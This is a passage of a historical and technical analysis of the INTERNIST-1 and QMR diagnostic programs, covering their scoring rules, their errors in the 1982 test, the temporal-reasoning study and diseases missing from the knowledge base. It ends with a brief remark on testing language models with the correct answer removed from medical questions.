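Pople gives an example of a disease that can cause a finding only under a condition that the program did not check. Portal hypertension is raised pressure in the vein that carries blood from the gut to the liver. It can produce varices, which are abnormal veins in the wall of the esophagus, and these can bleed so that the patient vomits blood. The INTERNIST-1 profile of one form of portal hypertension listed both varices and vomited blood, but it could not record that portal hypertension can explain the blood only if the patient has varices.

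Telling the program that the patient had no varices would lower the score for portal hypertension, by 15 points, for example, if varices had a frequency of 4. But portal hypertension would still receive its points for the vomited blood, and if the program concluded that diagnosis, it would still treat the blood as explained.

Pople saw two dangers in these unearned points. They could make the program choose the wrong disease. Even if portal hypertension was a correct diagnosis, the mistaken credit could stop the program from looking for another disease, because everything seemed to be explained. Pople pointed out that people with cirrhosis quite often have peptic ulcers too. If a patient with portal hypertension was vomiting blood from an ulcer, INTERNIST-1 could attribute the blood to the portal hypertension and finish without considering the ulcer.

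### Conclusions the program could not undo

INTERNIST-1 could not reverse a conclusion. If it had already concluded portal hypertension when an examination of the esophagus showed no varices, it could not reconsider the cause of the vomited blood. Pople wanted CADUCEUS, the planned successor, to use such a result to cancel the link between the blood and the portal hypertension.

A wrong conclusion also affected later diagnoses, because it removed findings that might have suggested the right disease and gave a bonus to diseases linked to the wrong one. A mistaken diagnosis of alcoholic hepatitis, for example, would give one form of cirrhosis an undeserved 60 points, two thirds of the 90-point lead that the program normally required.

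That required lead was the main protection against a false conclusion, but it did not always apply, and it compared a disease only with the others in its problem area. If the patient's real disease was outside that group, the program could rule out all the competitors and conclude the wrong disease by elimination. Pople acknowledged that the program could not check whether it was working on the right problem. It relied on later answers to change the scores and redirect it, but its logic did not guarantee that they would.

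In the same chapter, Pople argues that a preference for simple explanations is a good guide to what to investigate, but not a valid basis for a final diagnosis. A program that narrows its search this way must therefore be able to backtrack. INTERNIST-1 could drop a problem and take up another at any time before it reached a conclusion, but not afterwards.

### Related findings counted more than once

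Double counting related findings, such as the three signs of raised bilirubin, made these problems worse. It favors common diseases because evoking strengths partly reflect how common a disease is. Suppose a common disease has an evoking strength of 2 for each of the three findings, and a rare disease has a strength of 1. If the program counted the raised bilirubin once, the common disease would gain 10 points and the rare one 4, a difference of 6. Because it counts all three findings, the difference is 18, which brings the program 12 points closer to concluding the common disease without any further evidence for it.

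Double counting can also lower a disease's score. A disease that cannot explain the raised bilirubin receives three penalties for one unexplained problem. If each finding has an import of 3, the disease loses 30 points instead of 10.

Case 30-1969 shows how repetitive the findings in a real case could be. Four of the 24 findings that the program credited to chronic active hepatitis were jaundice, dark urine, conjugated bilirubin in the blood and bilirubin in the urine. Another four were raised levels of gamma globulin, the part of the blood protein that contains most antibodies, and of three kinds of antibody. A third of the supporting findings therefore came from two disturbances. The program still got the diagnosis right, and many of the same findings may also have counted toward the main competing diagnosis, primary biliary cirrhosis.

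Finin and Morris describe a simpler way of limiting the problem in MEDAS, a program for hospital emergency rooms. Its knowledge base marked groups of closely related symptoms for each disease. The first symptom in a group changed the probability of the disease, and the program recorded any others without changing the probability again. MEDAS covered only 50 disorders and nearly 600 symptoms, so marking the groups would have been a much larger job for INTERNIST-1. Miller and colleagues preferred to add an intermediate state, such as abnormal bilirubin metabolism, which would explain the related findings and count only once.

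### One illness treated as several problems

INTERNIST-1 could also make the opposite mistake and divide one illness into several problems. Pople's example is a patient hospitalized with a sudden, severe illness and a fever. The patient had leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that can damage several organs. Pople did not consider the case especially difficult, and the hospital's resident doctors diagnosed it correctly.

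According to Pople, most clinicians would have seen an acute feverish illness that involved the liver, the kidneys and the body as a whole. Because the patient had also recently been exposed to small wild animals, an experienced physician would probably have considered leptospirosis from the outset. INTERNIST-1 instead spent its first few rounds on partial problems, because it generally used only the evidence for the problem it was working on.

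The scoring helps to explain such poor starts. Pople writes that a large volume of data could draw the program toward a problem, even when much of the data was unimportant, and lead it to disregard a more specific and important finding. For instance, eight findings of evoking strength 1 add 32 points, while one finding of strength 3 adds only 20. A patient with liver damage may have many abnormal liver tests, some of which measure nearly the same thing, and together these can outweigh a single item of history such as contact with wild animals.

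Splitting illnesses such as lupus into a separate profile for each organ could add to the difficulty. Suppose the liver form of such an illness is competing with an ordinary liver disease, and the patient also has kidney damage. Neither profile explains the kidney findings, so both diseases lose the same number of points for them in the program's first comparison, and the gap between their scores does not change. A physician, however, would see the kidney damage as a reason to suspect the illness that attacks both organs.

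The links between the separate forms added points only after the program had concluded one of them, so they could not help if it chose the ordinary liver disease first. Miller and colleagues called this way of working on one problem at a time "tunnel vision".

To avoid errors like the one with the vomited blood, INTERNIST-1 would need to include the steps by which a disease causes a finding. But adding these steps could make it harder to recognize a single illness such as leptospirosis. Pople found that when a program had to settle each step in turn, it could fail to connect two distant findings to the same underlying cause.

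### Diseases that change each other's findings

In *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, Szolovits and Pauker thought the method worked well for diseases that occurred together if their findings did not overlap much or interfere with each other. It was weak at recognizing groups of related diseases, such as the different parts of an illness that affects the whole body.

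Their example of interference is a patient with two diseases, one of which raises the level of some ion in the blood while the other lowers it. Potassium is one such ion. The measured level depends on which disease is stronger and could take almost any value, including a normal one if the two effects cancel out.

In INTERNIST-1, a normal result would count against both diseases. If the abnormal level had a frequency of 4 in each disease, each would lose 15 points because its expected finding was absent. Listing a normal level in both profiles would not make sense, since neither disease usually produces one. The team could have written a profile for the combination, but there were far too many possible pairs to write one for each.

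Szolovits and Pauker thought such interactions were far more common than they might seem, because doctors treat most of the diseases they identify. Doctors often try to correct an abnormality that a disease has caused, which hides one of its findings. They also sometimes start treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis, which can leave a disease partly treated and harder to recognize.

Two diseases can also push a measurement in the same direction. Patil, Szolovits and Schwartz (1981), in *Causal Understanding of Patient Illness in Medical Diagnosis*, describe a patient whose potassium is very low because of both diarrhea and vomiting. The doctor knows only about the diarrhea. Diarrhea alone could not have lowered the potassium so far, so the size of the fall is a clue that something else is wrong. But INTERNIST-1 could only attribute a whole finding to a disease, not part of it. If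 it attributed the low potassium to the diarrhea, it lost the evidence of a second cause.

Their own program, ABEL, could divide an abnormality among several causes. It covered only disorders of the body's salts and acidity, where the quantities are well enough understood for this kind of calculation. In one demonstration, two days of diarrhea had left the patient with low potassium and acidosis (overly acidic blood). Given only the laboratory results, ABEL determined that the acidosis did not account for the low potassium and marked the potassium as still unexplained. It then tested diarrhea as a possible cause, and the loss of potassium from the gut fit the finding. INTERNIST-1 did not take this step in Case 17-1969, where it should have marked the low potassium as unexplained by encephalopathy and searched for another cause.

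Published accounts disagree about what INTERNIST-1 did with a finding that two diseases could share. Patil and colleagues write that it would let diarrhea explain all of the low potassium and also count all of it as evidence for vomiting. According to Miller and colleagues, a finding stopped counting toward any disease once it was explained. Both could be right if Patil and colleagues meant the stage before the program reached a conclusion, when a finding did count toward every disease that listed it. The printed run of Case 30-1969 supports Miller and colleagues on what happened after that stage, because none of the 24 findings credited to hepatitis appears in the later lists they printed.

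ABEL's approach would have been hard to extend to all of internal medicine. Szolovits and Pauker report that an unexpected finding tended to send the program straight to its most detailed level of analysis. That was tolerable in a narrow field but would require a lot of computation in a wider one, where few patients match the textbook exactly. Nobody knew enough about much of medicine to build such a model, either.

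### Why the program worked on one problem at a time

One advantage of the method was that it could diagnose several diseases in one patient. Unlike the team's first program, INTERNIST-1 could set aside findings that did not fit and return to them later.

The 1982 results show that this worked to some extent. The program correctly identified 25 major diagnoses in nineteen patients, so at least six were additional diseases in patients for whom it had already found one.

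Other programs of the period handled multiple diseases less well in some respects. Szolovits and Pauker describe how the Present Illness Program treated all diseases as alternatives unless its knowledge base linked them. It tended to produce many explanations, each built around a disease the patient probably had, without indicating which of them belonged together. MEDAS evaluated each disease separately and gave the physician a ranked list, but did not try to determine how many were present. INTERNIST-1 at least distinguished alternative diseases from those that might coexist.

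Pople (1977), in *The Formation of Composite Hypotheses in Diagnostic Problem Solving*, reported that working through the problems in sequence had given a correct diagnosis in the "great majority" of cases tested. The 1982 result, 58% of diagnoses found, is a more cautious guide because it comes from cases the team had not used during development. Pople already expected that a program that considered the problems together would reach the right answer faster in many cases and miss fewer diagnoses.

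The later critique adds that INTERNIST-1 was simple to control and "almost always converges, eventually" on a suitable view of the case. But it often began with the wrong problem, so it could not safely request expensive or dangerous tests early on. The results might be irrelevant to the patient's illness.

Pople cites studies in which physicians, somewhat like INTERNIST-1, formed a few hypotheses early, from very little information, and used them to decide what to ask next. People also tend to keep their first view of a problem, sometimes despite overwhelming evidence against it. But a physician faced with a baffling case can reinterpret findings that had seemed settled, which INTERNIST-1 could not do after reaching a conclusion.

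Considering all the problems together also has drawbacks. Pople estimated that ten partial descriptions of a patient's illness could combine in about ten million ways, and twenty in more than a trillion, so a program would still need rules of thumb to decide which combinations to examine. Finin and Morris point out that a preference for the fewest diseases can also lead to a very unlikely answer, because the program would choose one rare disease that explains everything over two common ones.

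Set covering also has difficulty with stray findings, because its basic form requires an explanation for every finding. A false-positive test or a misremembered symptom can therefore add a disease that the patient does not have. INTERNIST-1 could leave such a finding unexplained if the finding's import was 2 or less. The same rule would make it miss disease C in the abstract example, where the only remaining sign of C was an unimportant finding.

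## The pancreatitis case: location, timing and severity of findings

In Case 23-1969 of the 1982 test, the patient had pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, and the pancreas was pressing on the stomach. INTERNIST-1 instead diagnosed a hepatoma, a cancer that starts in the liver. Miller and colleagues explained that the program could not distinguish a pancreatic mass compressing the stomach from a liver mass doing the same.

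A physician could use the direction of the pressure as a clue, since the pancreas lies behind the stomach and most of the liver lies above it and to its right. INTERNIST-1 could not, because it treated each finding as a fixed phrase. According to Miller, the team wrote the site first, then the nature of the finding, then any modifiers, as in "abdomen pain right upper quadrant exacerbated by exercise". A physician can infer a good deal about anatomy from such a phrase, but the program only matched it against the same phrase in the disease profiles. The team's abandoned first program had stored some facts about where organs lie, but INTERNIST-1 had no model of the body.

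The program also could not link the phrases to one another. The published profile of alcoholic hepatitis has five entries for abdominal pain: acute, colicky, non-colicky, in the upper middle abdomen and in the upper right. A patient might have had a dull ache in the upper middle abdomen for months and a sudden pain in the upper right since yesterday. The user could enter both locations and the word "acute", but the program could not connect "acute" with the pain on the right.

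The team could have repaired Case 23-1969 by adding one phrase for a stomach pushed from behind and another for a stomach pushed from the right. But each phrase would cover only an arrangement that somebody had anticipated. Miller contrasts INTERNIST-1, which went straight from findings to diseases, with neurologists, who first work out which sites in the nervous system could produce the patient's findings and only then consider what disease might be at that site.

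### How severe, and how widespread

The test's two failures over severity concerned how low a patient's potassium was and how far a case of vasculitis had spread.

The program could handle degrees of severity when the team had divided a finding into grades. For example, the profile of alcoholic hepatitis has three entries for a raised level of the liver enzyme SGOT. Levels of 40 to 119 and of 120 to 400 each have an evoking strength of 2, which adds 10 points. A level above 400 supports the diagnosis less, with an evoking strength of 1, which adds 4 points.

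Many findings had no such grades. The same profile lists blood magnesium simply as "decreased", and the entry for potassium was presumably similar. If so, slightly low and dangerously low potassium would produce the same score, although the size of the drop can suggest a second cause, as in the patient with both diarrhea and vomiting described by Patil, Szolovits and Schwartz. Miller and colleagues do not say whether this failure occurred in Case 17-1969, where the program wrongly attributed low potassium to encephalopathy, or in another patient.

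More grades could have fixed the potassium problem, but probably not the vasculitis problem. How far a disease has spread depends on how many organs it has damaged and how badly, which no single finding shows. A disease profile was a flat list in which each item was present, absent or unknown. The program could therefore count a kidney finding and a nerve finding toward vasculitis without recording that the disease had reached two organs. In 1982 the team was already reorganizing the knowledge base to represent both kinds of severity.

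### One list for the whole illness

The user entered every finding into a single list, regardless of when it had appeared. In Case 30-1969, the patient's past thyroid operation and old peptic ulcer went into the same list as her current jaundice. Information about time appeared only in the wording of the phrases, where "HX" marked an item of history and other phrases included words such as "recent" or "abrupt onset".

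Miller shows what this left out by comparing two patients. The first has acute appendicitis, with pain that starts around the navel, moves to the lower right abdomen several hours later, and is followed within hours by a fever. The second has Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, and has had lower right abdominal pain and a fever for a long time before developing pain around the navel. A physician would find the two histories very different, but their INTERNIST-1 entries would be identical except that one would list "abdomen pain acute" and the other "abdomen pain chronic".

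Suppose acute abdominal pain has an evoking strength of 2 for appendicitis and an import of 3, and is missing from the profile of Crohn's disease. Entering it adds 10 points to appendicitis and subtracts 10 from Crohn's disease. That 20-point shift is much smaller than the 90-point lead the program normally needed. Miller offers the comparison of the two patients as an illustration, not as a case from the test. It does not prove that the program would have misdiagnosed either patient, because questions about other findings might still have separated the two diseases.

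Pople traced the difficulty of adding a timeline to the disease profiles. Many diseases have stages. In viral hepatitis, for example, tiredness and loss of appetite typically come before jaundice. For a patient's illness to fit such a disease, the findings of the early stage should precede those of the active stage. But a profile merged the findings of all stages into one list, without recording which stage each belonged to. Even if the user had entered a date for every finding, the program would have had nothing to compare the dates with.

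To check the order, the program would have had to decide which stage the patient was in at a given time, so each stage would have needed its own entry as a separate condition. Those entries would have added more of the intermediate steps that, in Pople's experience, could hide a single underlying disease. Writing them would also have taken enormous effort, because few published case series recorded how an illness developed over time.

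### Did the missing timeline reduce accuracy?

Miller and colleagues attributed three of the errors in the 1982 test to the program's inability to reason about time, though their discussion describes none of the three. Other researchers often cited this result as evidence that diagnostic programs needed a proper model of time. In *A Temporal Analysis of QMR* (1996), Aliferis, Cooper and four colleagues, including Miller, doubted that the result was strong enough evidence for that claim.

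They distinguished explicit from implicit time. A program with explicit time has a model of points and intervals, a way to place events in it, and rules for reasoning about them, such as that an event before an interval cannot coincide with one after it. QMR, like INTERNIST-1, had only implicit time. Its phrases contained the temporal information, and the program processed them like any other finding. In *A temporal analysis of QMR*, a preliminary report on the same work, Aliferis, Cooper and Bankowitz (1994) proposed that this might be enough because a human user does the temporal reasoning. A physician who hears that a patient's breathing suddenly became difficult can choose the phrase for an abrupt onset, so the program doesn't need the clock times.

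The first part of the study examined QMR's vocabulary and found that 776 of its 4,431 findings (17.5%) contained some temporal information. The study sorted these into 116 types and described the variety as "impressive". Two types covered findings or symptoms that migrate. Such a phrase could capture the moving pain of appendicitis, though the study does not report whether QMR had one for abdominal pain.

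However, the definition of a temporal finding was broad. The most common type (11.2% of the total) was a history of a disease or syndrome, and another 7.2% concerned diseases or behavior in the patient's family. Only 5.5% of the temporal findings mentioned a unit of time such as hours or days. Users also could not add a temporal description to a finding unless the phrase already existed.

The patients' records contained twenty kinds of temporal statement that QMR could not express. Some concerned treatment plans, and others concerned findings that come and go, repeated laboratory measurements, and the difference between new and old findings. Aliferis and colleagues thought these gaps would not reduce QMR's ability to reach a correct diagnosis. That is plausible for the treatment plans, which have little to do with diagnosis, but much less so for the rest, since whether a finding is new is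 often one of the first things a physician wants to know.

The second part of the study compared QMR's accuracy on cases with more and less temporal content. If the lack of explicit time was a handicap, QMR should have done worse on the cases with more. Ideally, the study would have run the same cases through one program with explicit time switched on and then off, but no program for general internal medicine had such a switch.

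The cases came from 105 consecutive patients admitted to Pittsburgh's Presbyterian University Hospital, and experienced users entered them into QMR. Aliferis divided each patient's history and physical examination into the smallest meaningful pieces of information and marked each piece as temporal or not, without knowing how QMR had done on the case. Each case's temporal content was the percentage of its pieces marked temporal, and the median divided the cases into a high and a low group.

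A case counted as a success if the main discharge diagnosis, or one clinically close to it, appeared anywhere on QMR's list of possible diseases. Aliferis and colleagues excluded 35 of the 105 cases, which left 70. In the excluded cases, the user had already entered the diagnosis, the case was not a straightforward diagnostic problem, the disease was not in the knowledge base, or QMR had produced no list.

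The odds of a correct diagnosis in cases with high temporal content were 0.70 times those in cases with low temporal content, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 1.83. For example, if QMR were right in 50% of the low-content cases, an odds ratio of 0.70 would mean it was right in 41% of the high-content cases, and the interval would run from 21% to 65%. The result is therefore compatible with QMR doing much worse on high-content cases, equally well, or better.

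The study made the same comparison for other properties that might make a case difficult:

| Property of the case | Odds ratio, high against low | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal content | 0.70 | 0.27–1.83 |
| Rareness of the main diagnosis | 0.71 | 0.26–1.94 |
| Length of the case | 0.60 | 0.23–1.57 |
| Number of diseases | 0.54 | 0.05–6.25 |
| Spatial information | 2.36 | 0.89–6.23 |
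| Uncertain statements | 3.06 | 1.15–8.13 |

Aliferis and colleagues wrote that none of these associations was statistically significant, but the one for uncertain statements was, because its interval excludes 1. It is also strange, since it means QMR did better on cases with more uncertainty. With several comparisons on only 70 patients, it may well be due to chance.

QMR showed no sign of doing worse on records that contained more spatial information, and may have done better, which is relevant to Case 23-1969. A record with more anatomical detail probably also gives the user more specific findings to enter. Those findings could outweigh QMR's lack of an anatomical model in most patients but still not help in a case where two organs press on the same place.

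Aliferis and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of temporal content from that of the other properties. In their most probable model, accuracy depended on temporal content together with the number of diseases, uncertainty and spatial information. When temporal content was high, the chance of a correct diagnosis was 17% if the other three were also high, and 80% if there were many diseases but little uncertainty. They concluded that there was no clear pattern. A clear pattern was very unlikely to emerge, because four properties with two values each give sixteen combinations, with an average of between four and five patients per combination.

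### Weighing the two results

Aliferis and colleagues made two good objections to the 1982 evidence. Three cases out of nineteen is 16%, but the 99% confidence interval runs from 2% to 47%, and the nineteen cases were far harder than average. A count of failures also does not show how many correct diagnoses an imperfect timeline might have turned into errors.

Aliferis and colleagues' own result has the same weakness as the first of these. They conclude in the abstract that the evidence supports implicit time causing no loss of accuracy, but 70 patients are too few to show this. In a separate Bayesian analysis, they estimated a 76% probability that QMR was less accurate on cases with more temporal content, and about a 25% probability that the odds of a correct diagnosis were less than half as high. They read this as no strong support for a harmful effect, which is fair, but it doesn't support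 the absence of one either.

The design may also have missed the kind of error at issue, because the percentage of temporal statements in a record does not show whether the diagnosis depended on timing. A record full of old illnesses would have high temporal content even if a single blood test settled the diagnosis, and a diagnosis of appendicitis might depend on one sentence about where the pain began. The measure of success was also lenient. Appendicitis and Crohn's disease could both appear on QMR's list for either of Miller's patients, and QMR would get full credit without distinguishing them. Aliferis and colleagues did report that the results hardly changed when they counted only the top 20% of each list, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

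Both results can be right. The 1982 errors suggest that the lack of a timeline sometimes mattered in very hard cases. The 1996 study looked for an average effect among ordinary hospital patients, with experienced users doing the temporal reasoning, and was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. The 1982 cases are more relevant to atypical illness, though there are few of them. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much timing matters more widely. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2017) calls it hard to estimate how often the course of a disease matters substantially in diagnosis, but points out that medicine's basic division of illnesses into acute, subacute and chronic depends on that course.

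Implicit time also depends on a skilled person choosing the phrases. Aliferis and colleagues described their conditions as practically a best case in this respect, and did not study how users chose phrases. The problem is harder when the data come straight from a hospital's records. In *Qualitative analysis of temporal information in Iliad*, Bouhaddou, Morgan and colleagues (1996) worked on converting the dated entries of an electronic medical record into the temporal terms already used in the knowledge base of Iliad, another diagnostic program.

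### Patients whose illness does not look typical

Of the documented errors, one involved anatomy, two involved severity, and three involved timing. Miller and colleagues counted the timing errors but did not describe them. The scoring rules suggest that the same omissions would cause trouble with other kinds of patients, but the published results do not include an example of each.

The clearest of these is a patient who sees a doctor early in an illness. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, loss of appetite, vomiting and fever each have a frequency of 4 and an evoking strength of 0. If a patient has all three, they add 3 points to the disease's score. If none has developed yet and the user enters them as absent, they subtract 45. The program could not distinguish a symptom that had not yet appeared from one that never would, so a rival disease that seldom causes these symptoms would gain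 up to 48 points on the correct one. The program's questions could make this worse, because in "ruling out" mode a truthful "no" about a symptom that had yet to appear could remove the correct disease from consideration.

A symptom that has already gone raises a similar difficulty. The profile has a single entry for fever, so if a patient had a fever last week but has none today, the user must enter it as either present or absent, and the choice shifts the score by 16 points. The problem would be worse for illnesses that flare up and subside, because their pattern over months may be the best clue to the diagnosis, and QMR still lacked a general way to enter a finding that comes and goes.

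Unusually mild or severe forms of a disease would cause problems where the vocabulary had no grades of severity. The program would count a borderline test result as full evidence for a disease and give an extreme result no extra weight. Anatomical errors like the one in Case 23-1969 are most likely when a diseased organ's most obvious effect is on a neighboring organ, or when it causes pain elsewhere in the body. The term for the finding then names the place where the problem appears, and the program lacks the knowledge of anatomy needed to trace it to its source.

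## The twenty-three rejected cases: diseases the program did not know

All the errors described so far involved diseases that had a profile in the knowledge base. Miller and colleagues set up the 1982 test that way, and Aliferis and colleagues later left out patients whose disease QMR did not cover. A physician using the program on new patients could not leave such patients out, because the diagnosis would not be known yet. Sooner or later a patient would have a disease with no profile, and INTERNIST-1 could not name it however clear the evidence was. The program could only conclude something else, defer, or leave findings unexplained.

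### Why the team rejected more than half the cases

The team rejected 23 of the 42 cases it reviewed because at least one major diagnosis in each had no profile in the knowledge base. This did not surprise Miller and colleagues, who estimated that the knowledge base covered roughly 70–75% of the major diagnoses of internal medicine. If a case has three major diagnoses, and each has a 75% chance of having a profile, the chance that all three have one is 0.75³, or about 42%. With 70% coverage, the chance is 34%. The team kept 19 of the 42 cases, or 45%.

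The calculation also suggests that the selection favored patients with fewer major diagnoses, a bias that Miller and colleagues do not discuss. At 75% coverage, a case with one major diagnosis has a 75% chance of getting into the test, but a case with five has only a 24% chance. The nineteen accepted cases had about 2.3 major diagnoses each, fewer than the three that the team assumed for an average case. The bias is only an inference, because Miller and colleagues do not report how many the rejected cases had. They do say that the excluded diagnoses were no rarer or more complex than the included ones, but that does not address how many diagnoses each patient had.

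They excluded these cases because the program could not reach a diagnosis missing from its knowledge base, so such a case "would not be a fair test for the system." This makes sense if the aim is to examine the program's reasoning, because a miss that was certain in advance shows nothing about the scoring or the problem areas.

But because the 23 cases were excluded, the test doesn't show how the program would have handled diseases it had no profile for. All 18 diagnoses it missed had profiles. It might have confidently named a wrong disease in most of the 23 cases, or it might usually have deferred, which would have been much safer.

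A rough guess is that the program would have found 41–44% of the major diagnoses across all 42 cases. This assumes that 25–30% of all major diagnoses had no profile, and that the program would have found 58% of the covered diagnoses in the rejected cases, as it did in the accepted cases. The true figure could well be lower, because findings caused by an unknown disease might have led the program away from the known diseases in the same patient.

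### A missing disease is not a missing finding

The test did record another kind of gap, in which the disease was in the knowledge base but a finding was missing from its profile or from the vocabulary.

Leaving one finding out of a disease's profile usually lowers its score by a limited amount. Suppose the finding has an import of 3 and should have had an evoking strength of 2. The disease scores 20 points too low, because it fails to gain 10 points and loses another 10 for leaving the finding unexplained. It can still rank first on its other findings.

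The program could not score a disease that had no profile. It found candidates by looking up each finding in an index of the diseases that could cause it. The team built this index by inverting the disease profiles, so a disease without a profile was never listed. Entering more findings could only bring up other diseases.

Adding a missing finding to the program takes one new entry, while adding a missing disease takes a whole profile. According to Miller, profiles contained 85 findings on average.

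### What the rules imply when the right disease is missing

The 1982 paper does not print a run of any rejected case. The published rules are precise enough to work out what should happen in a simple example, so the example below is derived from those rules rather than taken from a recorded run.

Suppose a patient has a single disease that is missing from the knowledge base. It causes six findings, *a* to *f*. The first four have an import of 3, and *e* and *f* have an import of 4. The knowledge base lists some of these findings under two diseases that the patient does not have, K and L, always with an evoking strength of 1. No other disease in the knowledge base scores high enough to matter.

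| Disease | Explains | Points added | Leaves unexplained | Points subtracted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | *a, b, c, d* | 16 | *e, f* | 40 | −24 |
| L | *a, b, e* | 12 | *c, d, f* | 40 | −28 |

K is a poor diagnosis. An evoking strength of 1 means K is a rare cause of each of the four findings it explains, and K does not explain the two most important findings. But K has the highest score, so the program builds the problem area around it.

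K and L do not compete, because each explains findings that the other does not (*c* and *d* for K, *e* for L). K is therefore the only disease in its problem area, so the required 90-point lead does not apply. The program concludes K without asking any questions, although K's score is −24, only 4 points ahead of L.

The program then removes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. L still explains *e*, which gives it 4 points, but loses 20 for *f*, so its score is −16. If nothing competes with L, the program concludes it as well. Because *f* has an import above 2, the program must then consider any diseases that list *f*. A single disease the program did not know has led to two wrong diagnoses and possibly a third. Any links from K or L would also add bonus points to related diseases, although the patient has neither K nor L.

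If another disease had explained *a*, *b* and *c* and scored close to K, the program would have asked questions to separate the two and might have deferred. So an illness that resembles few known diseases can get less questioning than one that resembles many. This is backwards, because an illness unlike anything in the knowledge base is a good reason to ask more questions.

Comparing competing diseases does not solve the problem, though, because diagnosis by exclusion works only if the right disease is in the problem area. If that disease has no profile, the last disease left can be wrong even if every negative answer is true.

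### Two ways the failure could look

In the example above, the program had trouble accounting for *e* and *f*. If K's profile had also listed those two findings, K would have scored 24 points and explained everything. The session would have ended with one diagnosis, and the physician would have seen the same kind of result as in a correct run.

This could happen most easily when the missing disease closely resembles a known one. An average profile has 85 findings, many of them common and nonspecific, so the profile of a related disease could plausibly include most of the patient's findings. The program would also disregard findings missing from that profile if their import was 2 or less.

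When important findings do remain unexplained, a physician at least has a clue that something is wrong. In Case 30-1969, for example, the arthritis and pleurisy were still unexplained after three correct diagnoses. But the clue is ambiguous, because a leftover finding could come from another disease or be one of the stray findings that most patients have. Pople adds that a finding may seem not to fit because the physician, or medicine as a whole, does not know enough about the disease.

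Pople describes how physicians sometimes dismiss findings as red herrings because they do not fit, although these may be the important findings if the physician has framed the problem wrongly. When a diagnosis left an important finding unexplained, INTERNIST-1 instead looked for another disease in its knowledge base.

### How a disease comes to be missing

Most of the diseases behind the 23 rejections were probably missing because nobody had written their profiles yet. Doctors already knew of these diseases, since the pathologists had named them in 1969. If a little over 500 profiles made up 70–75% of what was needed, the team had roughly 170 to 210 left to write. At two to four weeks each, those would take one person about six to sixteen years. These figures are rough because some profiles described bodily states or separate forms of one illness.

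Legionnaires' disease, a severe bacterial pneumonia, shows why finishing that work would not have closed the gap permanently. Physicians recognized the disease only in 1976–77, after an outbreak among people who had attended a convention in Philadelphia. Before then, neither a physician nor a program could have diagnosed it. The program could have chosen only other kinds of pneumonia, and because these also cause symptoms such as fever and cough, one of them might have explained most of the findings.

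Legionnaires' disease was recognized before there was enough material for a good profile. Miller explains that the first reports on a new disease describe single patients, and the profile writer has to piece the profile together from them. The team required that two separate groups had reported a finding, which would have kept out some early observations. Larger series of patients appeared around 1979–80, and Myers reviewed the profile again from scratch in 1980.

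For a few years, then, the knowledge base could have held a profile of the disease based on very few patients. That profile might omit findings that later proved typical, or give them the wrong frequency. A newly recognized disease can therefore cause both kinds of gap, first a missing disease and then missing findings. The team normally reviewed the literature on each disease every five to ten years, and sooner if major new information appeared.

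### The case for comparing diseases with each other

A minimum score would have stopped the program from concluding a disease at −24, but it could also have ruled out correct diagnoses in patients with several diseases. Each disease in such a patient loses points for the findings it doesn't explain, including those caused by the others. In the earlier example of a patient with diseases A, B and C, both B and C started at −10, so a minimum score of zero would have ruled them out at the outset.

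Comparing scores avoids much of this. If two liver diseases both fail to explain a patient's cough and chest pain, they lose the same number of points, so the gap between their scores stays the same. The comparison then depends on the findings that distinguish the two diseases, which is what a physician would want.

The best direct evidence for this approach is Sherman's comparison, in which a version of INTERNIST identified the correct birth defect in 34 of 35 cases and a version of the Present Illness Program in 30. The Present Illness Program used an absolute rule, under which it mainly diagnosed a syndrome when the syndrome's score exceeded 80% of its possible maximum and the average of this score and the share of the patient's findings that the syndrome explained was above 50%.

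In three of the cases where the two programs differed, the Present Illness Program was pursuing the correct syndrome, but stray or missing findings kept the syndrome's score below the absolute threshold. The INTERNIST version gave the same syndrome a modest score, but its lead over the others was large enough for a diagnosis. Sherman notes that stray and missing findings are common in birth defects, and atypical patients in general medicine would cause the same difficulty.

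Neither program reached a conclusion for one child with an underdeveloped thyroid gland. Both were evaluating the right group of conditions but lacked the laboratory results to choose between them. The physician had not needed those results because the treatment was the same for every condition in the group.

The advantage of the relative rule was small enough to be due to chance. In four cases only the INTERNIST version was right, and in no case was only the other method right. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight. The INTERNIST version was also more cautious than the program Miller and colleagues described in 1982, because it required even a syndrome that was alone in its group to double its lead before concluding it.

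### Why the advantage depends on a complete list

Sherman's database contained 50 syndromes, including the correct answer to each of the 35 cases. The cases covered only 13 syndromes. After the user entered the initial findings, the INTERNIST version had an average of 23 hypotheses, which always included the correct syndrome. The study therefore measured how well each rule picked the right answer from a list that contained it.

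A relative rule can accept the correct disease despite a poor score because every other disease fits even worse. If the correct disease is missing from the program's knowledge base, the rule can accept a wrong one for the same reason. The scores alone do not show which has happened, and Sherman observed that the size of an INTERNIST score did not seem to be related to how probable the disease was.

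An absolute rule can at least reject every disease on the list. K, with its four weak findings out of perhaps 85, would almost certainly have fallen short of the Present Illness Program's threshold. But a threshold would not reject a known disease that closely resembles the missing one. The Present Illness Program concluded a wrong syndrome in two of the 35 cases even though the right one was available, and in one of these it also concluded the right one.

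A diagnostic program could require both a good fit and a clear lead. In Sherman's cases, accepting a syndrome only when both programs had concluded it would have given 30 correct answers, no wrong ones and five unresolved cases. This would have been four fewer correct diagnoses than with the relative rule alone, but it would have added some protection against unlisted diseases. These figures are only a rough guide because the programs calculated their scores differently. A later probabilistic version of QMR instead assigned a probability to causes outside the model.

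Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the right disease is missing from the program's list. Sherman reports that 70% of birth defects go undiagnosed. If a program were used on all such children, many would have a condition outside its list, and some would have one that nobody had named. INTERNIST-1 lacked perhaps a quarter or more of the major diagnoses, so the danger was also substantial there. Sherman points out that neither program could detect that a problem might lie outside its field.

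Under the relative rule, the INTERNIST version also occasionally concluded a syndrome before the user had entered all the major findings the physician had noted. This caused no errors in the 35 cases, but when the right syndrome was missing from the program, the remaining findings could have revealed the mistake. Sherman suggested giving each syndrome a list of findings that the program must ask about before concluding it.

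### Removing the right answer from questions for language models

Researchers have recently used large language models to run the kind of test that the 1982 selection ruled out. They remove the correct answer from a multiple-choice medical question and see whether the model rejects the remaining ones. The comparison with INTERNIST-1 is imperfect because removing the answer does not remove the disease from the information the model has learned, so the model may still identify the disease and detect that it is not listed. The tests still measure whether a model will choose the best of several wrong answers when the right one is unavailable.

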